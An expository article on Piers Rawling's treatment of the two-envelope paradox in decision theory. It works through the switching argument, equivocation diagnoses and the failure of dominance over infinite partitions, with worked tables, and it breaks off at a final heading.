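# Piers Rawling's diagnosis of the two-envelope paradox

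## What is the two-envelope problem, and what did Rawling write about it?

The two-envelope problem, or exchange paradox, is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Someone puts money in one envelope and twice as much in another, shuffles them, and lets you pick one. Before you open it, you may swap it for the other. Swapping looks pointless because you can't tell the envelopes apart, yet a short calculation seems to prove that you should always swap. The philosopher Piers Rawling published three pieces on the problem between 1994 and 2000. His diagnosis centers on the principle of dominance, under which you may make a choice without knowing which case is real if you would make it in every possible case.

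Tyler (2014), in *The Two-Envelope Problem*, a master's thesis in operations research, notes that several papers trace the puzzle to a "necktie" problem that Maurice Kraitchik published in the early 1940s. Two men compare their neckties, and the owner of the better one must give it to the other. Each man reasons that the bet must favour him, because he can lose only the tie he has on but would win a better one, yet the bet can't favour both men.

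### The switching argument

A is the amount in the envelope you hold, and B is the amount in the other. The argument for swapping compares expected values, which are averages of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. Ackermans (2025) gives a simple example in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*: if you know that the envelopes hold $50 and $100, but not which is which, the expected value of yours is ½ × $50 + ½ × $100 = $75. Strictly, decision theorists rank options by expected utility, where utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. In the puzzle, money measures utility, so twice the dollars are worth twice as much to you.

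The switching argument then goes like this:

1. Let x be the amount in the envelope you hold, so that A = x.
2. One envelope holds twice as much as the other, so B is either 2x or x/2.
3. You have no clue which envelope is the fuller one, so each of these has probability ½.
4. If you keep your envelope, you get x.
5. If you swap, the expected value of what you get is ½ × 2x + ½ × x/2, which is x + x/4, or 1.25x.
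6. Since 1.25x is more than x, you should swap.

The argument states both payoffs in terms of x, the reference amount. If x is $20, for example, switching is appealing because you could gain $20 or lose $10, and the odds seem even.

Something has gone wrong, and de Canson (2017), in *The Paradox of the Two Envelopes*, collects the usual reasons for thinking so. The simplest is that whatever you believe about the contents of one envelope, you have the same grounds for believing about the other, so you can't rationally prefer either. In the $50 and $100 case, both have an expected value of $75.

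The argument also applies after you swap, because you again hold a sealed envelope and all six lines fit it equally well. By this reasoning, you should swap back, then swap again, without end. Each swap is supposed to raise your expected winnings by 25 per cent, so two swaps should multiply them by about 1.56, even though you end up with the envelope you started with.

The same kind of argument can be made for keeping your envelope. Let y be the amount in the other envelope. Yours then holds either 2y or y/2, with probability ½ each, so its expected value is 1.25y, which is more than y. By this reasoning, you should keep yours. The story gives no reason to start from x rather than y.

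Norton (1998), in *When the Sum of Our Expectations Fails Us*, makes the conflict clearer by using two players. Each gets one of the envelopes and computes an expected gain from swapping of a quarter of what they hold. But whatever one player gains from the swap, the other loses, so they can't both expect to profit.

Hardly anybody defends the conclusion. The problem, as Horgan puts it, is to explain adequately how the argument goes wrong. That is harder than rejecting the argument, because some arguments of the same form are sound. De Canson discusses a coin-flip case that has been in the literature since James Cargile's 1992 paper. You hold an envelope containing some amount x. The host tosses a fair coin, then puts 2x into a second envelope if it lands heads and x/2 if it lands tails. Here the sum in line 5 is right and you should swap. If you held $2, swapping would win you $2 on heads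 and lose you $1 on tails.

A diagnosis therefore has to find a fault that the original game has and the coin-flip game lacks. More generally, Ackermans requires a diagnosis to explain why the paradoxical argument fails while correct arguments with similar reasoning do not. Many writers argue that the letter x stands for different amounts in different parts of the argument. Rawling's best-documented claims concern another step, which you can see once you imagine opening the envelope.

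### Opening the envelope

In the version above, the envelopes stay shut until you have decided whether to switch. In another version, you may look inside yours first. Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, call this version the peeking case.

Looking inside your envelope changes the problem, because the two envelopes are no longer alike to you. If you find $16, the other envelope holds $8 or $32, and whether you should swap depends on how likely the host was to choose the pair $8 and $16 rather than the pair $16 and $32. If the two pairs were equally likely, the other envelope has an expected value of ½ × $8 + ½ × $32 = $20, and swapping gains you $4 on average. If you know that the host never puts more than $20 in an envelope, yours must hold the larger amount and you should keep it. Tyler points out more generally that a player who knows an upper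 limit should not swap after finding more than half of it.

In the opened version, a player can have a reason to swap without violating the symmetry of the game. In Norton's example, one player opens an envelope, announces that it holds $16 and offers to exchange it. The second player, whose envelope is still shut, can work out that it must hold $8 or $32. If the odds make the exchange good for the first player, the second player will calculate that it is bad for her, so their calculations agree. The announcement broke the symmetry by fixing the amount in one envelope but not the other.

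The paradox returns when you keep the envelope shut and reason about what you would find. Suppose that finding $16 would give you a reason to swap, and so would finding $32 or any other possible amount. Then it seems you can swap without looking, because you would have a reason to swap whatever the envelope contains.

### Dominance over a partition

We need a few more definitions to state that last step exactly, and a small game illustrates them. The two envelopes hold $1 and $2, $2 and $4, or $4 and $8, with each pair equally likely, and you get one of the two at random. De Canson uses a similar game, modelled on an example of Horgan's.

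A conditional expected value is an expected value calculated assuming that some fact holds. In this game, if A is $4, the other envelope is equally likely to hold $2 or $8, so the conditional expected value of B is $5.

A partition divides the possibilities into cases, exactly one of which is true. "A is $1", "A is $2", "A is $4" and "A is $8" form a partition of the small game. So do "A is the larger amount" and "A is the smaller amount".

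| Amount you hold (A) | Probability | Conditional expected value of B | Expected gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1/6 | $2.00 | +$1.00 |
| $2 | 1/3 | $2.50 | +$0.50 |
| $4 | 1/3 | $5.00 | +$1.00 |
| $8 | 1/6 | $4.00 | −$4.00 |

The overall expected value of B is the average of the conditional ones, each weighted by the probability of its case:

E(B) = P(A = 1) × E(B | A = 1) + P(A = 2) × E(B | A = 2) + …

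Here E stands for expected value, P for probability, and the vertical bar for "supposing that". For the small game, the sum is $3.50, which is also the expected value of A. Swapping looks good in three of the table's four rows, but the loss in the last row exactly cancels the gains.

Dominance over a partition is the principle that an option is better overall if it has the higher expected utility in every case of a partition. For example, a ticket that pays $3 on heads and $5 on tails is better than one that pays $2 on heads and $4 on tails, and you can know this before the coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* calls this principle "expectation conglomerability" and explains the thought behind it, which is that since the verdict is the same whichever case you suppose, you can accept it without supposing any of them.

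The principle follows from the weighted-average formula when the partition has finitely many cases and the expected values are finite. Each option's overall expected value is a sum with one term for each case. If every case has a nonzero probability and one option has the larger conditional expected value in each, then every term in that option's sum is larger, so the total is larger too.

The small game doesn't test dominance, because swapping loses when you hold $8. In any game with a largest possible amount, swapping loses when you hold that amount. For swapping to look better whatever amount you hold, the host must be able to keep doubling without limit, so the partition of possible amounts has infinitely many cases. Rawling examined whether dominance still holds for such a partition.

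### Rawling's three pieces

Rawling received his doctorate in logic and the methodology of science from Berkeley in 1989. He was on the philosophy faculty of the University of Missouri–St. Louis when all three pieces came out, and later moved to Florida State University. The full texts are not freely available, so the account of his views below relies on the abstract of the 1997 paper and on other scholars' reports.

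"A note on the two envelopes problem" appeared in January 1994 in *Theory and Decision* (Volume 36, Issue 1). It is six pages long and directly follows a much longer article on the same problem by Jordan Howard Sobel. Tyler cites the note several times, always in passing. By his account, Rawling works with a version in which the host fills one envelope, puts half or twice that sum in the other, and then gives you one of the two at random. This differs from the coin-flip case, where you know that your envelope was filled first. Tyler also cites Rawling on the difference between the amounts the host assigns to the first and second envelopes and the amounts in your envelope and the other one. He cites him again on treating the amount you hold as a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possibility under consideration.

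Tyler also reports that Rawling rejected both halves of a puzzle by the logician Raymond Smullyan, who restated the paradox without probabilities as two propositions that both seem provable but can't both be true. The first is that the amount you would gain by swapping, if you gain, is greater than the amount you would lose, if you lose. The second is that the two amounts are equal. Tyler doesn't give Rawling's grounds for rejecting them, and his wording is loose enough that these reports are better evidence of the note's topics than of its arguments.

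Norton's report of the same note is narrower and more specific. Line 3 of the switching argument, applied to every possible amount, requires infinitely many pairs to be equally likely, and no ordinary probability distribution allows that. According to Norton, Rawling and Sobel both mention non-standard mathematical ways to represent such a distribution. So the question of which rules of probability to adopt had already come up in 1994.

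It is central to the second piece, a 25-page article from November 1997. In *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes*, Rawling (1997) sets out to review earlier results, with somewhat simpler demonstrations, and to clear up what he sees as misconceptions about the problem. His abstract then states two theses, which assume different rules of probability. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For example, the chance that a fair coin eventually lands heads is ½ for the first toss plus ¼ for the second plus ⅛ for the third, and so on, which adds up to 1. Finite additivity is the weaker rule that requires such sums only for finitely many events.

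Rawling argues that, under countable additivity, the two-envelope problem illustrates how dominance over infinite partitions breaks down when expected utility is infinite. He also argues that, under finite additivity alone, dominance over infinite partitions can fail even when utility is bounded and there are only finitely many different outcomes.

The bibliography suggests that the second thesis was more than a late addition or a side-line, even though the abstract refers the reader to the paper's epilogue for it. Only four of the fifteen works listed are about the envelopes, and one of those is Rawling's own note. Most of the others deal with the foundations of probability and utility, including two by Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who argued that rational belief does not require countable additivity.

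In 2000 Rawling put finite additivity in the title of a 24-page chapter, "The exchange paradox, finite additivity, and the principle of dominance." It appeared in *Logic, probability and science* (Shanks and Gardner 2000), a volume in the Poznań Studies series that printed each contribution with a commentary by another author and a reply. Robert Gardner, one of the two editors, wrote the commentary on Rawling's chapter. The commentary must be short, because the chapter ends on page 72 and Rawling's reply begins on page 74.

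## Does the switching argument use one letter for different amounts?

The most common diagnosis of the switching argument is that x, the reference amount, stands for one sum when B is double and a different sum when B is half. You can't average 2x and x/2 to get 1.25x if the two x's are different numbers. ThatsMaths' *The Two Envelopes Fallacy* (2018) calls x a "slippery variable" for this reason. A better reference amount is the smaller of the two sums, which is the same whichever envelope you picked. Swapping is equally likely to gain or lose you that amount, so the expected gain is zero.

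### An example with two pairs

Suppose the host tosses a fair coin to decide whether the two envelopes contain $1 and $2 or $2 and $4, and then gives you one of them at random. There are four equally likely outcomes.

| Your envelope (A) | Other envelope (B) | A is the | Total (A + B) | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | smaller | $3 | 2 |
| $2 | $4 | smaller | $6 | 2 |
| $2 | $1 | larger | $3 | ½ |
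| $4 | $2 | larger | $6 | ½ |

A averages $1.50 when it is the smaller amount and $3 when it is the larger. The expected value of B is therefore

½ × (2 × $1.50) + ½ × (½ × $3) = $1.50 + $0.75 = $2.25,

which is also the expected value of A. The switching argument would put B at 1.25 × $2.25, or about $2.81. The extra 56 cents come from doubling and halving the same number. In the actual game, B is double when A tends to be low and half when A tends to be high, and the two effects cancel.

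Calculating with the total avoids the mistake. The total is equally likely to be $3 or $6 whether you hold the smaller amount or the larger, so it averages $4.50 either way. Each envelope is equally likely to hold one third or two thirds of the total, so each is worth half of $4.50 on average, or $2.25.

### Which reference amounts are safe?

The fact that x stands for different amounts doesn't quite explain the error, because the total varies too. It is $3 in two of the outcomes and $6 in the other two, yet calculating with it gives the right answer. Similarly, in the coin-flip game, where the host fills your envelope before the toss, your envelope could hold many different amounts, yet the 1.25x calculation is correct.

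In *Using Variables Within the Expectation Formula*, Schwitzgebel and Dever (2004) give two conditions for safely using a variable X in an expectation calculation. The "constant conditional expectation constraint" requires X to have the same expected value in every case of the partition. The "linearity constraint" requires the payoff in each case to be a linear function of X, meaning a fixed multiple of X plus a fixed sum. Schwitzgebel and Dever prove, for a finite set of outcomes, that when both conditions hold you can work out an option's value in terms of X, substitute X's expected value at the end, and get the correct result.

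In the two-pair example, the amount in your envelope breaks the first condition because it averages $1.50 in one case and $3 in the other. The total and the smaller amount both meet the condition. In the coin-flip game, the amount in your envelope also meets it, because the host fixes that amount before the toss and its expected value is the same on heads as on tails. The condition therefore distinguishes the two games, as a diagnosis must. The conditions also rule out the reverse argument in the coin-flip game, which takes the amount in the second envelope as X and concludes that you should keep yours. The expected value of the amount in the second envelope is four times as high on heads as on tails.

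The same mistake can occur with a single envelope. In another of Schwitzgebel and Dever's examples, an envelope holds $1, $2, $3 or $4 with equal probability. You can take $3.50, or you can open the envelope and receive its contents, doubled if they are $1 or $2. If X is the amount inside, you get 2X or X with even odds, so opening seems to be worth 1.5X on average. Since X averages $2.50, that comes to $3.75, and opening looks better. Counting case by case gives only $3.25, because the doubling again applies only to the low amounts.

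They include the linearity constraint because matching averages aren't always enough. Suppose an envelope holds $10 if a coin lands heads and either nothing or $20, with even odds, if it lands tails. X then averages $10 in both cases. One bet pays X on heads and X² on tails, and another pays X² on heads and X on tails. In terms of X the two bets look identical, and substituting $10 for X gives a value of $55 for each. But the first is worth $105, because the average of the squares of 0 and 20 is 200, not 100.

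### Mahtani's restriction and Ackermans's replacement

Anna Mahtani reached a similar rule from the philosophy of language. In her book *The Objects of Credence*, she argues that how confident you are in a claim can depend on how the claim picks out its subject. Mahtani (2024), in *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, gives the example of Tom, who is confident that George Orwell is a writer but doubts that Eric Blair is, because he doesn't know that they are the same man. She argues that the way a payoff is described matters in the same way in a decision table, which lists what each option yields in each case. Describing a payoff as "double the amount in my envelope" is therefore not equivalent to naming a sum.

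Under Mahtani's restriction, you should describe each outcome in such a table so that your expectation of its value, under that description, is the same in every case. "The amount in my envelope" fails this test in the two-pair example. Fusco (2024), in *Diagonal decision theory*, notes that Mahtani was refining Horgan's proposal that outcomes be stated only in terms that pick out the same thing in every situation you consider possible. Fusco worries that a ban of this kind is too broad, because someone who wakes up not knowing what day it is would have to stop thinking about "today". Taken strictly, Horgan's proposal would also rule out the total in the two-pair example, which might be $3 or $6, whereas Mahtani's restriction allows it.

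Fusco prefers to interpret the description separately in each possible situation. "I get the envelope I actually have" is then worth the smaller amount in situations where you hold the smaller amount, and twice that where you hold the larger. Getting the other envelope is also worth either the smaller amount or twice that, so each option has an expected value of 1.5 times the smaller amount. Mahtani (2024), in *Replies to commentators*, objects that you aren't unsure which envelope the phrase refers to. It refers to the one in your hand, and you don't know what that envelope is worth, as you might not know what it weighs. The objection seems fair, but Fusco's result doesn't depend on the theory of meaning used to reach it. You get the same figures by taking the smaller amount as the reference amount, which Schwitzgebel and Dever's conditions already permit.

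Ackermans has two objections to Mahtani's restriction. First, it depends on how you divide the table into columns. If you use a single column for "whatever happens", every description passes, because there is no second column to compare it with. Second, in games with no upper limit on the prizes, the amount in your envelope can have an infinite expected value both when it is the smaller amount and when it is the larger. The two expectations then match, so the restriction is satisfied and, according to the table, you should still swap.

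Ackermans's replacement is a condition called ratio commensurability. You choose a unit Z and measure both envelopes in it, as A/Z and B/Z. The comparison is safe if you can divide the possibilities into finitely many cases such that:

- in each case, A/Z and B/Z are fixed numbers;
- Z has the same expected value z in every case, and z is an ordinary number other than zero.

Ackermans proves that the expected value of A/Z is then the expected value of A divided by z, and likewise for B. Measuring in Z divides both expected values by the same number, so it can't change which is larger. If Z is the total, z is $4.50 in the two-pair example, and the expected value of each envelope measured in Z is $2.25 ÷ $4.50 = ½. If Z is A, the second requirement fails.

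This condition improves on Mahtani's wording but is not a large advance on Schwitzgebel and Dever, whose linearity constraint already excludes the single-column table. In the two-pair example, B can be $1 or $4 when A is $2, so no single formula gives B from A. Schwitzgebel and Dever also set infinite expectations aside in their notes, as cases that need different treatment, whereas Ackermans writes that exclusion into the condition.

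### Does x really change its meaning?

The objection so far has been that x takes different values in different cases. Equivocation is a more specific fault, in which a word or letter changes meaning during an argument. Whether the switching argument equivocates depends on what x means, and Ackermans separates three arguments that people treat as one.

In the naive argument, x is the actual number of dollars in your envelope, and the expected value of your envelope is also supposed to be x. The argument therefore equivocates between an actual value and an expected one. In the two-pair example, the expected value of A is $2.25, an amount that no envelope ever holds. If the two values happened to coincide in some other game, the symmetry between the envelopes would make the expected value of B equal to x as well, not 1.25x.

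In the ratio argument, x is a unit of measurement that varies from one possibility to the next. Ackermans finds nothing wrong with the arithmetic of this version, even though it is the one that best fits the popular complaint about a variable that changes its value. The last column of the table above shows that B ÷ A is 2 in half the outcomes and ½ in the other half, so its average is 1.25. The error is in the final step, which relies on the rule that you should swap whenever the average of B ÷ A is greater than 1. A ÷ B also averages 1.25, which shows that the rule is invalid. Swapping at a ratio of 2 gains you only $1 if you hold $1, while swapping at a ratio of ½ loses you $2 if you hold $4. A varying unit is not always a problem, either. The dollar changes in value, and people usually calculate in dollars without making mistakes.

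The argument from an impoverished sample space keeps x constant. A sample space is the set of possibilities to which you assign probabilities, and this one has only two members, that the other envelope holds 2x and that it holds x/2. In both, x is the actual sum in your envelope, so it stands for the same amount. Ackermans accepts that the two possibilities are equally likely and that, within this small set, the other envelope holds 1.25x on average. The set leaves out your uncertainty about how big x is.

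Leaving out an uncertainty is often harmless. You can ask how likely it is that the President of the European Commission is a woman without listing everyone who might hold the post. In the envelope game it matters, because the size of x affects what you gain or lose by swapping. In the two-pair example, you gain $1 by swapping if you hold $1, gain 50 cents on average if you hold $2, and lose $2 if you hold $4. Weighted by their probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, these add up to zero. The paradox appears when you compare the switching argument with its mirror image, which fixes the sum in the other envelope instead. The two arguments leave out different things, so we have no reason to expect them to agree.

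Only the naive argument equivocates, and its equivocation differs slightly from the one in the popular diagnosis. For the other two arguments, it is more accurate to blame the unit of measurement than the meaning of the letter.

### Are the odds really even?

Jackson, Menzies and Oppy found the fault in the probabilities instead. Their article, *The Two Envelope 'Paradox'* (1994), assumes that there is only a finite amount of money in the world. They argue that the 1.25x calculation is valid only if, for every amount A might be, B is equally likely to be double or half that amount. This can't be true in a finite game, because no envelope can hold double the largest possible amount. In the two-pair example, the odds are even only if you hold $2. The other envelope certainly has more if you hold $1 and less if you hold $4.

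Schwitzgebel and Dever describe this as the most frequently cited solution to the finite, closed-envelope case, but they think it is too strict. In one of their examples, you toss a coin. On heads you draw a card marked 0, 2 or 4 and win half that number of dollars. On tails you draw a card marked 1 or 3 and win two dollars more than the number. The number on the card, X, averages 2 either way, so you can correctly calculate the value of the game as ½ × ½X + ½ × (X + 2), or $2.50. Yet heads and tails are not equally likely given any value of X, because an even number means the coin landed heads and an odd number means it landed tails.

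Ackermans also disputes that the even odds are false when x just means "whatever is in my envelope". In the two-pair example, the probability that B is double is 1 if A is $1, ½ if A is $2 and 0 if A is $4, which averages out to ½. So line 3 of the switching argument is true before you learn or suppose anything about A, but false as a claim that the odds are even for every particular amount. Jackson, Menzies and Oppy are right that the odds can't be even for every amount in a finite list. But a calculation can be sound without even odds for every amount, so their absence doesn't fully explain why this one is unsound.

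### Did Rawling make the charge of equivocation?

There is no good evidence that Rawling attributed the paradox to using one letter for different amounts. The abstract and keywords of *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes* concern dominance, additivity and infinite partitions, and don't mention the use of variables. Schwitzgebel and Dever list the article among earlier discussions that they think offer insight into the decision but do little to clarify what is wrong with the absurd calculation. They see some similarity to their own approach in work by Richard Jeffrey, Charles Chihara and Horgan, but don't say the same of Rawling's.

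The nearest thing to a hint that Rawling thinks the argument uses one letter for different amounts is Tyler's report that the 1994 note discusses the amount you hold as a rigid designator. That doesn't show that he thinks so, and it may suggest the opposite. If x rigidly names one sum, it names that sum whether B is double or half, so x doesn't stand for two different amounts.

Rawling's claim about dominance could be true even if the diagnosis in this section is right, because the two address different arguments. Clark and Shackel, who have written on the infinite version, report that "everybody agrees" that the finite cases are solved. Philosophers do agree on the verdict, but the exchanges of 2024 and 2025 show that they still disagree about how to explain it. In *The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Chalmers says that his own analysis, which he wrote up in 1994, resolves a "numerical" paradox but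 leaves a "decision-theoretic" one. Fusco suspects that the literature is so large partly because there are two separate phenomena, one of which arises only in infinite cases.

The version of the switching argument that withstands this objection doesn't use x. On a paradoxical distribution, swapping is favourable whatever amount you hold, and you can argue for it one amount at a time, using the correct odds for each. Every sum is an actual number of dollars, so there is no letter whose value could change. The remaining step to question is the move from the separate amounts to the overall verdict, which relies on dominance over an infinite partition.

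## Why can switching look better for every amount and not be better overall?

Rawling's first thesis is that dominance over an infinite partition fails when expected utility is infinite. This thesis assumes countable additivity. To check it, we need a game that really favours swapping at every amount.

### A game that favours swapping at every amount

The paradox can arise even for someone who starts with definite probabilities for the sums in the envelopes. Broome (1995) showed this in *The two-envelope paradox* by describing several distributions that generate it, after some writers had suggested that it couldn't happen. Rawling cites Broome's article in his 1997 paper. Norton later set out a family of such distributions and noted that Barry Nalebuff in 1989 and Elliot Linzer in 1994 seem to have used members of it before Broome.

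In Norton's family the amounts are powers of two, and each pair of amounts is k times as likely as the next smaller pair, where k is between ½ and 1. If k were 1, all the pairs would be equally likely, which no ordinary distribution allows. If k were ½ or less, large amounts would be too rare for swapping to pay. Broome's example has k = ⅔, so the pair $2^n and $2^(n+1) has probability (1/3)(2/3)^n. A host could run this game with a coin that lands tails two times in three, much as Ackermans describes. The host starts with $1 and $2, doubles both amounts after each tail, and stops at the first head.

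| Pair | Probability | Weighted gain if you hold the smaller | Weighted loss if you hold the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $2 | 1/3 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| $2, $4 | 2/9 | +2/9 | −2/9 |
| $4, $8 | 4/27 | +8/27 | −8/27 |
| $8, $16 | 8/81 | +32/81 | −32/81 |
| … | … | … | … |

The last two columns give the dollars you would gain or lose by swapping, multiplied by the probability of being in that position.

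Suppose you hold $4. Either you have the larger half of the $2 and $4 pair, which has probability 1/9, or the smaller half of the $4 and $8 pair, which has probability 2/27. The odds are 3 to 2, so the other envelope holds $2 with probability 3/5 and $8 with probability 2/5. On average it is worth $4.40. The odds are the same for every amount x above $1:

E(B | A = x) = 2/5 × 2x + 3/5 × x/2 = 1.1x

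If you hold $1, the other envelope certainly holds $2. So swapping is favourable at every amount, even without assuming that the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much.

The expected value of each envelope is infinite. The $1 and $2 pair has a probability of ⅓ and an average of $1.50, so it contributes 50 cents to the expected value of whichever envelope you hold. The next pair contributes about 67 cents and the one after that about 89 cents. Each pair is two thirds as likely as the one before it but holds twice as much, so each contribution is a third larger than the last and the total grows without limit.

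Choosing different probabilities wouldn't avoid this. For swapping to look better when you hold $4, the weighted gain in the $4 and $8 row has to exceed the weighted loss in the $2 and $4 row. The same holds all the way down the table, so the entries must keep rising. Each pair contributes three times its weighted gain to the expected value of an envelope, so that value is a sum of ever-larger positive numbers, which is infinite. Norton extends an earlier proof by Nalebuff to show that any symmetrical game of this kind, with no negative prizes, has infinite expected values if it generates the paradox. Infinite expected utility is therefore necessary for the paradox here, as you would expect from Rawling's thesis.

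### Three ways of adding up the same game

The overall expected gain from swapping should be the sum of all the entries in the last two columns of the table. Norton shows that this sum depends on how you group the entries.

You can group the expected gain from swapping by A, the amount you hold. Holding $1 contributes +1/6, $2 contributes 2/9 − 1/6 = +1/18, $4 contributes +2/27, and $8 contributes +8/81. Every term is positive and the total is infinite, so apparently you should swap.

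If you group by B, the amount in the other envelope, the signs reverse. The terms are −1/6, −1/18, −2/27, −8/81 and so on, so apparently you should keep your envelope.

You can also group the gains and losses by pair of amounts. The $1 you gain by switching from $1 to $2 cancels the $1 you lose by switching from $2 to $1, and every other row of the table cancels in the same way, so the total under this grouping is zero.

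All three calculations use the same entries. Norton compares them with the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which seems to equal 0 if you bracket it as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … and 1 if you bracket it as 1 − (1 − 1) − (1 − 1) − …. In the envelope game, the gains alone and the losses alone each add up to infinity, so the overall expected gain is undefined.

If the expected values were finite, the grouping wouldn't matter, and the expected gain from switching would have to be zero. By symmetry, swapping A for B has the same expected gain as swapping B for A. But each gain is also the negative of the other, so both must be zero.

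If dominance held over the partition by A, it should also hold over the partition by B, and you would have to conclude both that swapping is better and that keeping is better. This contradiction strongly supports Rawling's thesis. Rawling may have had similar groupings in mind when he wrote of "perspectives" on the envelopes, but he doesn't explain the word in his abstract.

Norton proves that your average gain from swapping never settles on a value, however many games you play. If you pick out only the games in which you find $16, swapping does gain you $1.60 per game in the long run, and a similar gain holds for every other amount. But when you count all the games together, your average gain or loss per game will, after enough games, more likely than not exceed any sum you choose, however large. Sooner or later you win or lose an amount large enough to outweigh all your earlier results.

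### What happens if you cap the game

Limiting the amounts to $8 or less helps show what happens to the apparent profit. Only the first three pairs are then possible. If they keep their relative odds of 9 to 6 to 4, their probabilities are 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19.

| Amount you hold | Weighted gain from swapping |
|---|---|
| $1 | +9/38 |
| $2 | +3/38 |
| $4 | +4/38 |
| $8 | −16/38 |

The loss at $8 exactly cancels the three gains, as it did when the three pairs were equally likely. If you raise the cap to $16, swapping becomes favourable at $8 as well, but the loss moves up to $16 and grows from about 42 cents to about 49 cents. Each time you raise the cap further, a larger loss at the new top amount balances all the gains below it.

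When you remove the cap, there is no longer a top amount at which switching loses, so every row of the table shows a gain. Each gain still has an equally likely loss of the same size further down. Clark and Shackel (2000) make the same point in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* about adding up one amount at a time. Wherever you stop, you have counted a gain, such as from switching $8 for $16, but not yet the matching loss from switching $16 for $8.

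### Others who restrict dominance

Arntzenius and McCarthy published the same diagnosis in *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* in January 1997, before Rawling's article came out that November. They too deny that an option with the higher finite expected value in every case of a partition must have the higher expected value overall. *Two Envelope Paradox Solution*, an online critique, criticizes them for not explaining why this principle is false.

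Speaks (2008), in a course handout called *The two-envelope paradox*, summarises an argument that swapping is pointless because you are exactly as likely to gain $4 by swapping as to lose $4, and the same is true of every other possible gain. Speaks replies that we already knew that swapping unopened envelopes was pointless, and that the argument doesn't show where the reasoning for swapping goes wrong. That seems right. The conflict between the partition by A and the partition by B does show where the mistake is, and Speaks offers much the same explanation.

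Chalmers (2002), in *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox*, makes the failure of dominance easier to see by making the two amounts independent. The host fills each envelope separately by tossing a coin until it lands heads, and puts in $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. This is the prize from the St. Petersburg game, and its expected value is infinite. Any sum you find in your envelope is finite, so you would want to swap it for the other envelope. But the host filled both envelopes in the same way, so you have no reason to swap before looking.

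Nothing here is double or half of anything else, so a shifting reference amount can't be the cause. Chalmers concludes that dominance reasoning is not valid in general. When a prize has an infinite expected value but always turns out to be finite, every actual result falls short of the expected value. You would therefore want another go after seeing any result, but it doesn't follow that you should want one before you know the result.

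Speaks reproduces a story by Arntzenius and McCarthy in which switching every time leaves you worse off. God lets you play a St. Petersburg game in which the prize is days in Heaven, and you win a finite number of them. The next morning he offers you a new game if you give up your winnings and spend that day in Hell. The new game has an infinite expected value, so you accept. You accept for the same reason every morning after that, and so you never leave Hell.

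Chalmers thinks dominance is safe when expected values are finite and the sums come out the same in any order, provided your choice doesn't affect which case is real. He suspects it is also safe in some infinite cases, but leaves open what the weakest restriction is that would make it safe. In his abstract, Rawling identifies where a breakdown occurs but doesn't claim that one occurs wherever utility is infinite, so his thesis doesn't settle that question either.

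### Clark and Shackel's finite average

Clark and Shackel thought that blaming infinity was too easy. In Broome's game, if you work out the expected gain for each amount you might hold and then average those gains, the answer is infinite, and a sceptic can dismiss it as meaningless. So they put forward a game, which they credit to Robert Black, in which that average is an ordinary number. The pair $1 and $2 has probability 1/6, and each later pair $2^n and $2^(n+1) has half the probability of the pair before it plus an extra (1/4)^n. The weighted gains when you hold $1, $2, $4, $8 and so on are

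1/12 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 7/12,

or about 58 cents. Swapping is favourable at every amount, and the average of the gains is perfectly well defined.

The game is ingenious, but Rawling's condition still applies to it. The expected value of each envelope is still infinite, because the contributions from successive pairs rise towards $1.75 instead of shrinking towards zero. Grouping by B gives −7/12 and grouping by pair gives zero, so the three groupings still give different results.

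Clark and Shackel also describe a version in which you don't keep either envelope. If you swap, you receive whatever you would have gained or pay whatever you would have lost. If you don't, you get nothing. Neither option has an infinite expected value, which they take to show that infinite expectations aren't the source of the paradox. But the possible gains still add up to infinity, and so do the possible losses, so the expected value of swapping is undefined. Rawling's phrase "infinite expected utility" is slightly too narrow for this version, and it would be better to say that dominance can fail when the expected gain doesn't have a definite value.

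Their own solution is to keep the averaging but group by pair. They argue that this is the only method that includes each gain together with its matching loss at every stage of the sum. The answer is then zero, so you should be indifferent about switching.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that this goes beyond standard decision theory. They define an act's expected utility as a sum over its possible outcomes, and only if the order in which you add them makes no difference. The sum for swapping depends on the order, so decision theory doesn't rank swapping against keeping. They also find the appeal to symmetry unconvincing. Everyone agrees that the complete sum should contain a matching loss for every gain, but it doesn't follow that you must add the two together first. And if the symmetry of the envelopes is enough to show that you should be indifferent, you don't need a special way of calculating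 averages.

Clark and Shackel, in *Decision Theory, Symmetry and Causal Structure*, respond that a sum only needs to converge in the order given, and that calculating an expected value case by case is a standard technique. They accuse Meacham and Weisberg of ignoring the problem. They think the right grouping depends on how the situation came about. They compare the envelopes with Newcomb's problem, in which your choice is evidence of how much money is already in a box but can't change the amount. Many philosophers think decision theory must consider causes to handle that case, and Clark and Shackel want it to do the same here.

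Their best evidence is a second game. The host fills your envelope first, with the same probability for each amount as in the original game, and then puts half or double that amount in the other, also with the same odds as in the original. Clark and Shackel say that you should swap in this game, for an average gain of 7/12, but be indifferent in the original. Yet every combination of amounts, such as $4 in your envelope and $8 in the other, has the same probability in both games. If all you care about is how much money you get, it's hard to see why the order in which the host filled the envelopes should matter.

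Meacham and Weisberg also have the better definition of expected value, which leaves the expected gain undefined when the gains and the losses both add up to infinity. The outcomes of the game have no natural order, so a total that depends on their order isn't a property of the game itself. Ackermans uses a definition that also leaves the expected gain undefined in this case.

The two sides also disagree about the opened version. Clark and Shackel hold that you should be indifferent to swapping even after looking in your envelope, unless you find the minimum of $1. They argue that opening the envelope doesn't change the contents, and that a general policy of swapping can't benefit both players. Meacham and Weisberg answer that once you have found, say, $16, only two outcomes are possible, and an ordinary two-term calculation favours swapping. Swapping after looking but seeing no advantage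 before looking would be inconsistent only if dominance held, and it doesn't. Their answer is more plausible because it leaves decision theory alone where all the sums are finite.

### Should you be indifferent?

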